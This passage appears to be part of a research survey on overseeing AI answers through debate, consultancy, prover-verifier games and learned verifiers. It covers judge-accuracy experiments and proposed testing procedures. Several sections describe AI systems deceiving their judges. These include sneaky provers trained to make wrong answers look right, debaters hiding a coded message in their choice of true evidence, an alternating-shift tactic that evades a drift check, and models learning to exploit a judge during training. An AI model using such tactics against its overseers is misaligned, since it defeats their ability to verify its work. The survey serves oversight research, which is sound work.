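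A judge can also correct for an advocate's selection of evidence by demanding stronger evidence. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) describe an employer who wants to hire an applicant only if their performance in two past jobs was good enough on average, but has time to interview only one past employer. Suppose each performance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the required average is 0.5. Applicants will naturally point to their better job, so if the employer accepts anyone who can show one score above 0.5, a quarter of decisions will be wrong. Raising the requirement to two thirds reduces this to a sixth, and no other rule does better.

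For some questions, the judge should pick at random what to check. Suppose three facts are each equally likely to be favourable or not, and the judge wants to accept if at least two are favourable but can check only one. The best fixed rule gives the wrong verdict in 25% of cases. If the speaker instead names two facts as favourable and the judge checks one of them at random, 19% of verdicts are wrong.

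These numbers hold only for small, tidy problems where everybody knows the rule and the judge sticks to it. Glazer and Rubinstein say they aren't proposing a general theory of debate. The qualitative lesson is that a judge should interpret evidence by considering who chose it and what else they could have chosen.

Making checks easier can also lead a persuader to reveal less. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a persuader who designs a public message and audience members who each decide whether verifying it is worth the effort. As verification gets easier, the persuader's best message becomes less informative, because messages that push people's beliefs to extremes would attract more scrutiny.

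### Human debaters and consultants

Michael and colleagues tested selective disclosure with people who were good at it. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. As in Khan and colleagues' later experiments, the questions were about a story that the judge couldn't read. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, with human judges throughout:

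| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New characters quoted per round, out of 500 | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |

Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more genuine evidence. Human consultants quoted more per round than the two human debaters together, and their sessions lasted longer. By the end, the judge had seen 5.8% of the story in an average consultancy, compared with 3.5% in an average debate.

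Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The judges knew that a consultant might be hiding something, and told the researchers that this made consultancies much harder to judge, but they couldn't tell from this alone what had been left out.

Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote more because nobody has a reason to believe their unsupported claims. In debate, even a claim without a quotation gains credibility when the opponent doesn't refute it. The same reasoning applies in the single-pixel game.

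GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges when it acted as a lone consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. With GPT-4, adding an opponent brought no measurable improvement, perhaps because there was less deception to expose. Current models are far more capable than that version of GPT-4, so these results are no reason to trust a lone consultant today.

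The 10-point gap between human debate and consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, and the participants changed over those months. The p-value calculation also treats sessions as independent, although many shared stories or questions.

Debate also fails if the judge doesn't wait for the reply. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could respond to the other. In 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases.

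### Choosing which pixels the judge sees

How well someone selected evidence is hard to measure in a story. It is easier to measure with images, because a program can test many selections to find which ones fool the judge. *AI safety via debate* reports an experiment in which the judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time.

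In the debate version, one player named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted better. The players could choose any pixel that contained ink, but couldn't lie about what it showed. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge. With four pixels, the judge was right on 48.2% of images when the pixels were random and 85.2% when the players chose them.

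The liar had to name a digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar could switch to a different wrong digit during the game, and the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A judge should therefore make both sides state their answers before showing any evidence.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 looks much like an 8 with a piece missing. An honest player could have refuted the 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules let players reveal only pixels with ink, so they could not show that something was absent. Quotations have the same weakness, since no single quotation can show that a story never mentions something.

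This experiment compared debate with random pixels, but not with a lone advocate who picks the pixels. A replication in August 2026 added that comparison. It used six sets of images, two versions each of digits, clothing and small colour photographs. The judge saw four of each image's 36 cells. In consultancy, the advocate said what the image supposedly showed and picked all four cells. In debate, an opponent picked two of them. The advocate gave whichever answer it could defend best, so the experimenters could measure how often honesty was its best strategy.

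The first judge was fixed and had learned only from random cells. As the experimenters moved the lone advocate from random choices to the best possible ones, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the image set. When the advocate had an opponent, accuracy ended between 4 points below and 2 points above its starting level. When advocates made the best possible choices, the judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy (a lone advocate) on all six image sets, by 5 to 23 points.

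But debate beat a much simpler method by only 2.9 points at best. That method showed the fixed judge every possible set of four cells and averaged its outputs. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by preventing the advocate from showing rare combinations of cells that misled the judge.

The experimenters then trained new judges on the cells the players actually chose, with the correct labels. Judges that could also see the advocate's answer reached 94.4% on digits in consultancy. They reached about 94% in debate when each side picked two cells at once, and 88% to 89% when the sides took turns picking single cells. These judges had learned to accept the advocate's answer most of the time and to penalise answers that the cells contradicted. No form of debate was clearly better than consultancy for these judges.

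The fixed judge, like the judge who calculated odds of 35 to 1, mistook picked evidence for a random draw. Training corrected this, and the opponent then had little to add. The result may not apply to text, because a few random cells usually give some information about a digit, while a few random lines of a novel rarely help answer a particular question. The debaters also couldn't use words, so they couldn't explain anything the judge couldn't work out for itself.

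### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

A debater can also select true evidence for a purpose unrelated to the verdict. In the ten-passage example, if an advocate for a true answer has to show four of the seven supporting passages, it can choose them in 35 ways. Every quotation would be genuine and the verdict would be right, but the choice could still influence what the judge believes about something else. The advocate could also use the choice to send one of 35 messages, or about five bits of information, to a reader with whom it had agreed on a code.

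*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this problem. In one example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, while picking evidence that suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge would reach the right answer, but would also form an opinion about the maintenance crew that nobody had debated.

Their mathematical results concern the doubly-efficient debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the version with probabilities:

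1. For each step of a long task, Alice estimates the probability that the result is "yes".
2. Alice also knows a hidden fact. If it is true, she raises every estimate by a small amount, and if it is false, she lowers every estimate by the same amount.
3. Bob makes his own estimate of each probability and disputes Alice's only if the two are too far apart.
4. If Bob doesn't object, the protocol uses Alice's estimate to draw the result of that step at random, and the result becomes part of the record that the judge sees.

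One result reveals almost nothing about the hidden fact, but many together can reveal it, just as enough tosses can show that a coin is slightly biased. If Alice shifts each estimate by Δ over T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record reveals a fixed share of the hidden fact. If Δ stays below a certain limit, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the task itself comes out "yes".

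With the published constants, that limit lets Alice shift each estimate by only about 0.04 percentage points, even for the tasks least sensitive to errors. Δ²T would then reach 1 only after nearly six million steps, so in a debate of a few hundred steps, the leak the theorem guarantees is almost zero. An advocate who picks four passages out of seven can convey far more in one turn. Still, the theorem shows that even strict accuracy requirements on every statement don't eliminate the leak completely.

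The theorems also measure how much the record reveals about the hidden fact, not how much it misleads the judge. Revealing that a bridge lacked maintenance might even be useful. Holland and colleagues mention deliberately distorting the judge's beliefs as an alternative aim but don't analyse it, and they ran no experiments with language models.

Their proposed remedy also lets Bob object that Alice's estimates have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, even if each was close enough by itself. The judge then compares the average of her estimates with the average of human judgements on the same steps. Holland and colleagues prove that an honest Alice still wins a true claim at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts every estimate by at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 0.7% of the time. The constant d depends on the task and is at least 150.

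The check needs a lot of sampling. The window W must be longer than 256 steps for the check to catch shifts that Alice could otherwise get away with, and halving the smallest detectable shift takes a window four times as long. A dispute about one step already takes about 20 million sampled judgements, so sampling each of 257 steps as heavily would take more than five billion. The check also lowers the guarantee for an honest Alice from 67% to 60%.

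Alice may be able to evade the check as well. It looks for an average drift in one direction, so she could signal the hidden fact with shifts that cancel out. If the fact is true, she could raise her estimates on odd-numbered steps and lower them on even-numbered ones, and if it is false, she could do the reverse. A reader who knew the pattern could then recover the fact. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make the record confidential. The check also doesn't apply to the choice between seven genuine passages, because no estimate is wrong and there is nothing to average.

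### What the countermeasures cost

An opponent is the most general defence against selective disclosure, because the judge doesn't have to guess what is missing. This defence requires a second system that is about as capable as the first and tries to win. The opponent also uses some of the judge's limited attention, as in the image game, where it picked half of the cells. Adding an opponent can still be worthwhile. Human debates were about a third shorter than consultancies because judges reached a decision sooner. But an opponent has no incentive to object to a hidden aim that doesn't affect the verdict, unless the rules reward it for doing so.

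Showing the text around each quotation is easy to automate and helps with quotations that mislead out of context. In the story about the freighter, a few more lines might show that Orrin mentioned the fuel to calm a nervous crew. But the judge has to read more. If a program added 500 characters on each side of a 250-character quotation, the judge would see 4.5% of an average story in Michael and colleagues' experiment, more than the 3.5% that an entire human debate revealed. Surrounding text also doesn't help if the decisive passage is in another chapter.

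A judge that requires a minimum amount of evidence will reject some true answers. Suppose the judge requires four of the seven supporting passages, and an honest advocate has a 60% chance of finding each one. The advocate will find at least four only 71% of the time, so the judge will wrongly reject 29% of true answers. If the advocate finds each passage 80% of the time, wrong rejections fall to about 3%. The judge also has to count separate facts, because an advocate could otherwise reach four by splitting one passage in two or quoting the same point twice.

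A judge who knows how an advocate chose the evidence can discount it without an opponent or extra reading. But if the three passages were a random draw, a judge who assumed that the advocate had picked them would throw away evidence worth 35 to 1. Learning the right discount takes practice on questions with known answers, against advocates as skilled as those the judge will face later. The image judges got that practice from thousands of labelled pictures. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study saw the right answer after every session, but dishonest consultants still fooled them 40% of the time.

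## Training models to give answers a weaker verifier can check

A model judge can practice far more than those people did, and the system that supplies the answers can learn at the same time. In a *prover-verifier game*, the verifier trains to tell right answers from wrong ones while the prover trains to persuade it. If this goes well, the verifier learns to accept only answers backed by evidence that can't be produced for a wrong answer, and the prover learns to provide that evidence when its answer is right.

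Anil and colleagues proposed the game in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. The verifier scores when it answers correctly, and the prover scores whenever the verifier answers "yes", even wrongly. Both therefore gain from clear evidence when the right answer is "yes". But when it is "no", the prover gains by deceiving the verifier, so the verifier has to learn to ignore any message the prover could also have sent when the answer is "no".

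### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether the game produces a sound protocol depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions, and most of them fail to produce one. If the prover commits first, it does best to send nothing informative, because any information about the right answer would help the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can pick a rule that gives the right answer to that one question and never learn to check anything. If both choose at once, they can get stuck in a state where the verifier ignores the prover and the prover has no reason to send anything useful.

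In the two versions without such a flaw, the verifier commits to a rule before the question appears, and the prover then finds its best response. When neither side can do better in this order, the game has reached a *Stackelberg equilibrium* led by the verifier. Anil and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, reaching this equilibrium is equivalent to having a sound and complete protocol.

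One experiment tested the idea on small images that contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to report the colour but could look at only part of the image. It learned to treat the prover's message as coordinates and look there. When the plus had the wrong colour, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like a plus of the right colour, and the verifier rejected it.

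High accuracy during training doesn't show that the verifier is checking the prover's claims, because it may have learned to spot some accidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with wrong answers. To test this, the researchers froze the verifier and searched for messages that would fool it. It still rejected about 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a prover that always helped rejected none. The researchers note that their search may have been too weak to find some convincing false proofs.

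### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. They wanted to address a problem with training a model only to get the right final answer. The model did well, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

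The researchers wanted solutions to be *checkable*, which they define by two conditions:

completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it

soundness: on every problem, the verifier rejects any incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family

The soundness condition covers fewer provers than the standard definition because it leaves out stronger or differently built models. The completeness condition is stricter than the standard one, since it requires the prover to be correct as well as convincing. Neural networks won't satisfy either condition perfectly, so the experiments measured how close they came.

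Training went in rounds:

1. A new small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. A new prover learns by reinforcement learning. For each problem, its instructions tell it to be either *helpful* or *sneaky*. A helpful prover should write a correct solution, and a sneaky one should write an incorrect solution that looks correct.
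3. The new prover's solutions go into the next verifier's training data.

Both models restart from the same weights every round, so only the verifier's data changes. In theory, the prover's reward has to follow two rules. A solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing must earn more. The reward that worked best in practice bends the first rule. If v is the verifier's score minus the average score for the prover's solutions to that problem in that role, then:

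reward = v, if v is positive and the solution fits the role

reward = −v, if v is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1, if v is zero or negative

A sneaky prover earns 0.5 if its solution is wrong and scores 0.5 above average, but loses 0.5 if a solution with that score is correct. The prover loses a full point for an unconvincing solution in either role, so it has to be convincing before anything else.

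A reward that followed the first rule more closely did worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this reward led the two roles to write in different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

### Results on school mathematics

The researchers measured each finished verifier's robustness by training separate sneaky provers against it and counting the training steps until one succeeded. These attacks used three kinds of reward. From the second round on, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three for the full 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

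When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute budget, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Better training settings might have fixed both problems.

The verifier stood in for a person, so the results with people matter more. In later rounds, contractors given the same 45 seconds judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well as on the starting model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. Contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, but this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

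The sneaky mistakes became subtler during training. Early ones were often obvious, but a later solution might be sound except that it turned one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The researchers suggest using such solutions to train models that look for errors. The training also produces a model that is good at making wrong answers look right, which is a hazard outside the laboratory.

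The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss in accuracy is called the *legibility tax*.

These results come from one set of easy problems. The contractors could presumably have solved most of them with more time, so the 45-second limit only imitates an ability gap. The method also needs the right answer to every training problem. Using it for questions that people can't answer would therefore depend on habits learned on answerable questions carrying over, which Kirchner and colleagues didn't test.

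### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The helpful prover in that game had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the two jobs, and Yegon Kim and Juho Lee did so in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a *solver* only for correctness and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. It receives the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

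Their theorem concerns the equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The translator and verifier reach it if and only if the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution. The solver can still be wrong, in which case the translator carries over the wrong answer and the verifier should reject it.

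Kim and Lee tested the idea on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The ordinary game lowered accuracy by nearly 35 percentage points compared with the solver, while the decoupled game lowered it by 0.1 points, or about one problem in the test. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

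The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. The ordinary prover could not reason before beginning its proof, while the translator started from a complete solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the ordinary prover's low score. They also used small, old models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and a verifier with 1.5 billion) and ran no tests with people. The translations became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first. The experiment shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but it gives only weak evidence that the translator's output is easier for a person to check.

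A separate translator also raises a question that a single prover doesn't: whether the translation describes how the solver reached its answer. It may not, just as the Lean proofs can differ from the written argument they accompany. That is acceptable if the judge only wants to know whether the answer is right.

### A fixed verifier and its guarantee

All the verifiers discussed so far were neural networks that learned what to accept. Amit and colleagues instead train a model against a fixed algorithm that a person has written and proved sound. They call the result a *Self-Proving model*.

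In one experiment, a model computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves that its answer is right. For 35 and 21, the answer is 7, and a simple proof is the equation 7 = 2 × 21 − 35. Any number that divides both 35 and 21 must also divide 2 × 21 − 35, which is 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 7 divides both numbers. It doesn't need to know how the model found the equation.

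One training method has the model imitate dialogues that the verifier accepted. These can be hard to collect, but one can sometimes build the question from the proof. For example, to get a large prime p and the factors of p − 1, one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. In a second method, the model produces its own proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts, which works only if some pass at the start.

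The guarantee has two halves. One is the verifier's soundness, with error level s, which holds for every question and every prover. The other is an average:

verifiability = Pr(the verifier accepts the model's answer), for questions drawn from a given distribution

If verifiability is 96% and s is 1%, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. If users start asking very different questions, the model may fail to prove most of its answers, but the verifier is no easier to fool. With a learned verifier, however, unfamiliar questions can raise the false acceptance rate without anyone noticing.

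Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of their second method. But the reward often comes from a test suite, which can pass incorrect programs and so doesn't provide the soundness guarantee.

### What a learned verifier can promise

To write a fixed verification algorithm, someone must first define precisely what counts as a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) considers tasks where this is impractical, such as deciding whether a program matches a description written in English. The verifier in the paper learns from labelled examples and can ask the prover questions over several rounds.

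Hammond and Adam-Day found that the result of Anil and colleagues depends on restrictions, such as a prover that never randomises. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium of the single-message game may not be a sound protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define a game that scores the prover and the verifier on their worst case rather than their average. In this game, the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the sound and complete protocols, provided that such a protocol exists. For example, a verifier that always fails on one particular question in a thousand, and never on the others, has an average error of 0.1% but a worst-case error of 100%.

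Ordinary training minimises average error, though, and nobody can test a neural network on every input. For the main experiment, the researchers had a model insert a small bug into half of a set of solutions to programming exercises. GPT-4o acted as prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as verifier, over eight rounds of training. The two best protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier that had trained alone. One had the verifier question a single prover, and the other had it question two provers that couldn't communicate with each other.

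Part of that gain may reflect a poor baseline. The training data included only the cases that the verifier had judged correctly, which made the lone verifier increasingly likely to reject any answer. When the researchers corrected the training data, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' accuracy changed little on average.

Hammond and Adam-Day approximated the worst case by running each test program ten times and counting the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did better than the lone verifier on this measure too. The measure covers only the programs in the test set and the provers that trained with the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method, in its current form, should not be taken as a guarantee of safety.

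| | Wrong answers rejected | Against which provers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Proving models | On every question, except with a small proved probability | All | On average, for questions like those in training |
| Neural interactive proofs, at equilibrium | On every question, with high probability | All that the game allows | On every question, with high probability |
| Neural interactive proofs, as tested | At a measured rate | The trained GPT-4o provers | At a measured rate |
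| Kirchner and colleagues, as tested | At a measured rate | The trained provers and three kinds of attack | At a measured rate |

*How to Avoid Debate* uses the term *interactive argument* for a guarantee that holds against every prover whose computing time is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem. A false proof may exist, but no such prover can reliably find one. This is weaker than a guarantee against all provers, but it is still a theorem, so it is much stronger than a failed attack, which covers only the provers we tried.

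The usual evidence that a learned verifier works is that attempts to fool it have failed. In two stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model acting as verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that provers were told to defend. A prover trained against that verifier might succeed more often. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) reports no sign that a model had learned to game the verifier under test, but the tests could detect only large effects. They also did not cover an obvious tactic, rewording an answer so that the verifier picks out fewer claims to check.

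### Combining a learned verifier with trusted checks

The learned verifiers depended on simpler checks to label their training examples. Kirchner and colleagues used a program that compared final answers, and Hammond and Adam-Day ran test cases. A verifier can also use such checks when it judges a new answer. Code execution, retrieval or a proof assistant checks the parts of the answer it can, and the learned verifier judges the rest.

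*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system of this kind for judging finished agent runs. An ordinary program coordinates language models in six roles. The models pick out the claims in the run, turn them into conditions, carry out procedures to test them and review the evidence. The system gives its verdict with the test results and a list of what remains unsettled. On 445 recorded runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the strongest model-only verifier in the comparison. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that broke the task's stated condition, and the system produced an input that showed the failure. Models still choose which procedures to run, though, and because the evaluation used recorded runs, it didn't test the system against a prover trained to fool it.

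In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) used a string match during training. A searcher collects documents, and a generator answers from them or declines to answer. The documents count as sufficient if one of them contains the known answer or if the generator's answer matches it. The searcher earns a point when the documents are sufficient and the generator chooses to answer. The generator earns a point for answering correctly from sufficient documents or for declining when they are insufficient.

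With Qwen3-8B as both searcher and generator, average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 47.2%, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier methods. When the searcher's reward ignored the generator's decision and used only the sufficiency check, accuracy fell by 2.2 points. The generator also tended to decline to answer too often, a completeness failure. The researchers reduced this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones, to teach it to answer from imperfect evidence.

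Park and colleagues point out that the string match can miss a paraphrase or accept a document that mentions the answer by chance. Their searcher and generator also cooperate. The researchers added only irrelevant or weakly related documents and left misleading evidence to future work. A searcher rewarded for misleading the generator would be the natural counterpart of Kirchner's sneaky prover. Researchers could train it with fabricated reports like those Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write.

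An adversarial prover matters in a combined system because it can choose where to make its mistakes. Suppose that running code exposes 70% of wrong answers and the learned verifier accepts 10% of the rest. The combined system then accepts 3% of wrong answers. If the prover learns to make only mistakes that execution can't reveal, that rate rises to 10%, and it rises further as the prover discovers what the learned verifier misses. Stress tests should therefore concentrate on mistakes that no trusted check covers. The system should also reject any answer that fails a sound check of a necessary condition, because averaging that result with the learned verifier's score could let a persuasive explanation outweigh a counterexample.

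### Which assumptions training can weaken

Training helps most with one of the five assumptions, that the evidence supports the conclusion. The verifier gets better at finding the faulty step, and the helpful prover learns to write steps that are easier to follow.

Training can also make the verifier rely less on the assumption that the prover left out nothing decisive. A verifier trained against many sneaky provers can learn what a complete case usually contains and reject one that lacks it. If the game has several rounds, it can learn to ask for what is missing. But it learns only which omissions are typical, so training on other stories would not teach it a detail specific to this one, such as Orrin having left a brother at the port.

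A verifier that sees only the prover's text still needs string matching to catch a well-made forged quotation, however long it trains. It also can't learn whether a particular source is right. At most, it can learn that some kinds of sources are wrong more often than others.

Whether the verifier learns to check what the judge wants to know depends on its training labels. Kirchner's program checked only the final number, so it labeled a solution correct even if it contained two mistakes that cancelled out, and the verifier was trained to accept it. Further training on those labels would make the verifier better at predicting whether the number is right, even if the judge wanted to know whether the reasoning was valid.

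## Testing the protocol before and during training

Aiming stress tests at mistakes that no check covers is one part of testing an oversight protocol. A developer also needs to know whether the checks help this particular judge, and whether they keep helping once a model trains against its verdicts. Using questions with known answers, the developer can find out in five steps:

1. Measure the judge's accuracy alone, with arguments only, with check results only, and with both.
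2. Plant false claims with known errors, and count how many the judge accepts.
3. Measure the false acceptance rate again with an opponent optimised to win.
4. Change the check results in finished transcripts, and record whether the verdicts change.
5. Repeat the tests during training, and whenever the judge or the models it oversees change.

### What each part adds

In the "checks only" version, the judge might see labelled quotations without commentary, or a program's inputs and outputs without anyone's explanation of them. The comparisons between versions are more informative than any single score:

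| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Checks only beats the judge alone | The check results contain something the judge can use |
| Both together beat checks only | The arguments help the judge interpret the results |
| Both together do worse than checks only | The arguments mislead the judge, as in Khan's test with quotations |
| Arguments only does as well as both | The judge ignores the checks, or they settle nothing important |

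The developer should also work out how well the judge would do by deferring to the AI system. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. The system is right 75% of the time. If the judge answers the questions they know and accepts the system's answers to the others, accuracy rises to 85% (40% + 0.75 × 60%). That is higher than either achieves alone, but the judge has accepted every mistake the system made on the questions they couldn't answer.

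Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this strategy partly explains why people who could chat with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they sent the model no messages. People probably asked more about the questions they found hard, so this doesn't show that asking did harm. But it gives little evidence that cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes.

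They then recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer and researched it online. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its claims. The questions did not help overall. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

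Average accuracy can hide this problem because, if a system is usually right, judges who trust it more will usually score higher. A test should record the judge's confidence before and after each stage, and report the change separately for right and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, so their results are weak evidence of how people would judge a full debate.

### Planting known errors

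The developer needs to test the judge on two kinds of false claims and should report the results separately. Claims that fail a trusted check, such as those with invented quotations, test whether the judge pays attention to the check. Claims that pass, such as those with genuine but irrelevant quotations, test the judge's own reasoning. The test should also include true claims, to measure how often the judge wrongly rejects them.

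If a judge accepts none of 59 planted false claims, the developer can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate is below 5%, since a judge with a 5% rate would have only a 4.8% chance of accepting none. This bound applies only to claims like the planted ones.

Good test material takes a lot of work to produce, because experts have to locate the error in each flawed solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of this kind. After the removal of unreliable items, four of them cover medicine (222 solutions), graduate-level science (382 solutions), mathematics (190 solutions) and Python programs (1,266 items). The fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, and experts marked 4,022 of its sentences individually. Experts wrote some of the flawed solutions, and models wrote others, which experts reviewed.

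The datasets can be used to score a judge on whether it recognises that a solution is flawed and on whether it finds the same error as the expert. A judge can do well on the first score by rejecting solutions that look careless, which would fail against a careful liar. Part of the Python dataset contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify the fault. A judge that approves them is checking only the conclusion, not the reasoning. The score for finding the error is less certain because a language model decides whether the judge and the expert described the same one.

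### Adding an opponent that tries to win

Unlike a fixed set of planted errors, a real opponent can search for whatever persuades a particular judge. Before paying for a training run, a developer can imitate such an opponent by having a model write many answers and submitting the one the judge rates highest.

The research group Arcadia Alignment used this method in 2026 to rehearse debate training on 28 questions. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, acting as the judge, scored every pair. The group could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of a given number of solutions the judge scored highest.

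When there was no critic, choosing from more solutions to programming problems made the solver win more often but lowered the share of its solutions that were correct. Adding a critique removed this effect. Also choosing the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference, though 28 questions are too few to detect a small one. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critique helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean proofs.

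The method costs about $500 per question with the reply round. It can find only tricks that the model already uses occasionally, but training can make a rare trick common and spread it to every question.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which trick a model would learn first. They multiplied two rates that a developer can measure before training:

exposure = how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong

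In 12 of the 36 main runs, a small model learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict what training will do. The model rarely produced the patterns by itself, so the researchers had to plant them beforehand, which makes the prediction less certain for patterns that arise naturally.

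The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. When most attempts at a problem fail, a wrong answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly. Stress tests should therefore include questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Optimising debaters to persuade can also help the judge, as it did when Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* describes a tournament between instructions for debaters, in seven styles such as rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. After each round, a model rewrote the winners to produce new competitors. Instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, although this comparison used a small model and only ten questions. In an example run with 100 questions, rational argument led for most of the 20 rounds, but deception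 overtook it in the last two, which a test that ended after 15 rounds would have missed.

### Whether verdicts follow the evidence

In the fourth step, the developer reverses the result of a check, of any kind, and sees whether the verdict changes. Khan and colleagues did this with quotations by switching their labels. The verdict should usually change if the answer depends on the reversed result, and stay the same if that result is irrelevant. The developer needs to test both cases because, in the experiment with limited queries, a small judge often gave weight to true but irrelevant statements.

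Elasky and colleagues propose a similar audit for critics. Before using a critic, a developer should find out whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or merely summarises them. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of two scores:

F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers accepted / (all right answers + all answers accepted)

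F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (all wrong answers + all answers rejected)

A judge that accepts everything from a system that is right 61% of the time has 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 38%.

The table compares debate with consultancy. Unlike in earlier studies, the consultant chose its own answer. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself:

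| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge verifies in consultancy | Judge verifies in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
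| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

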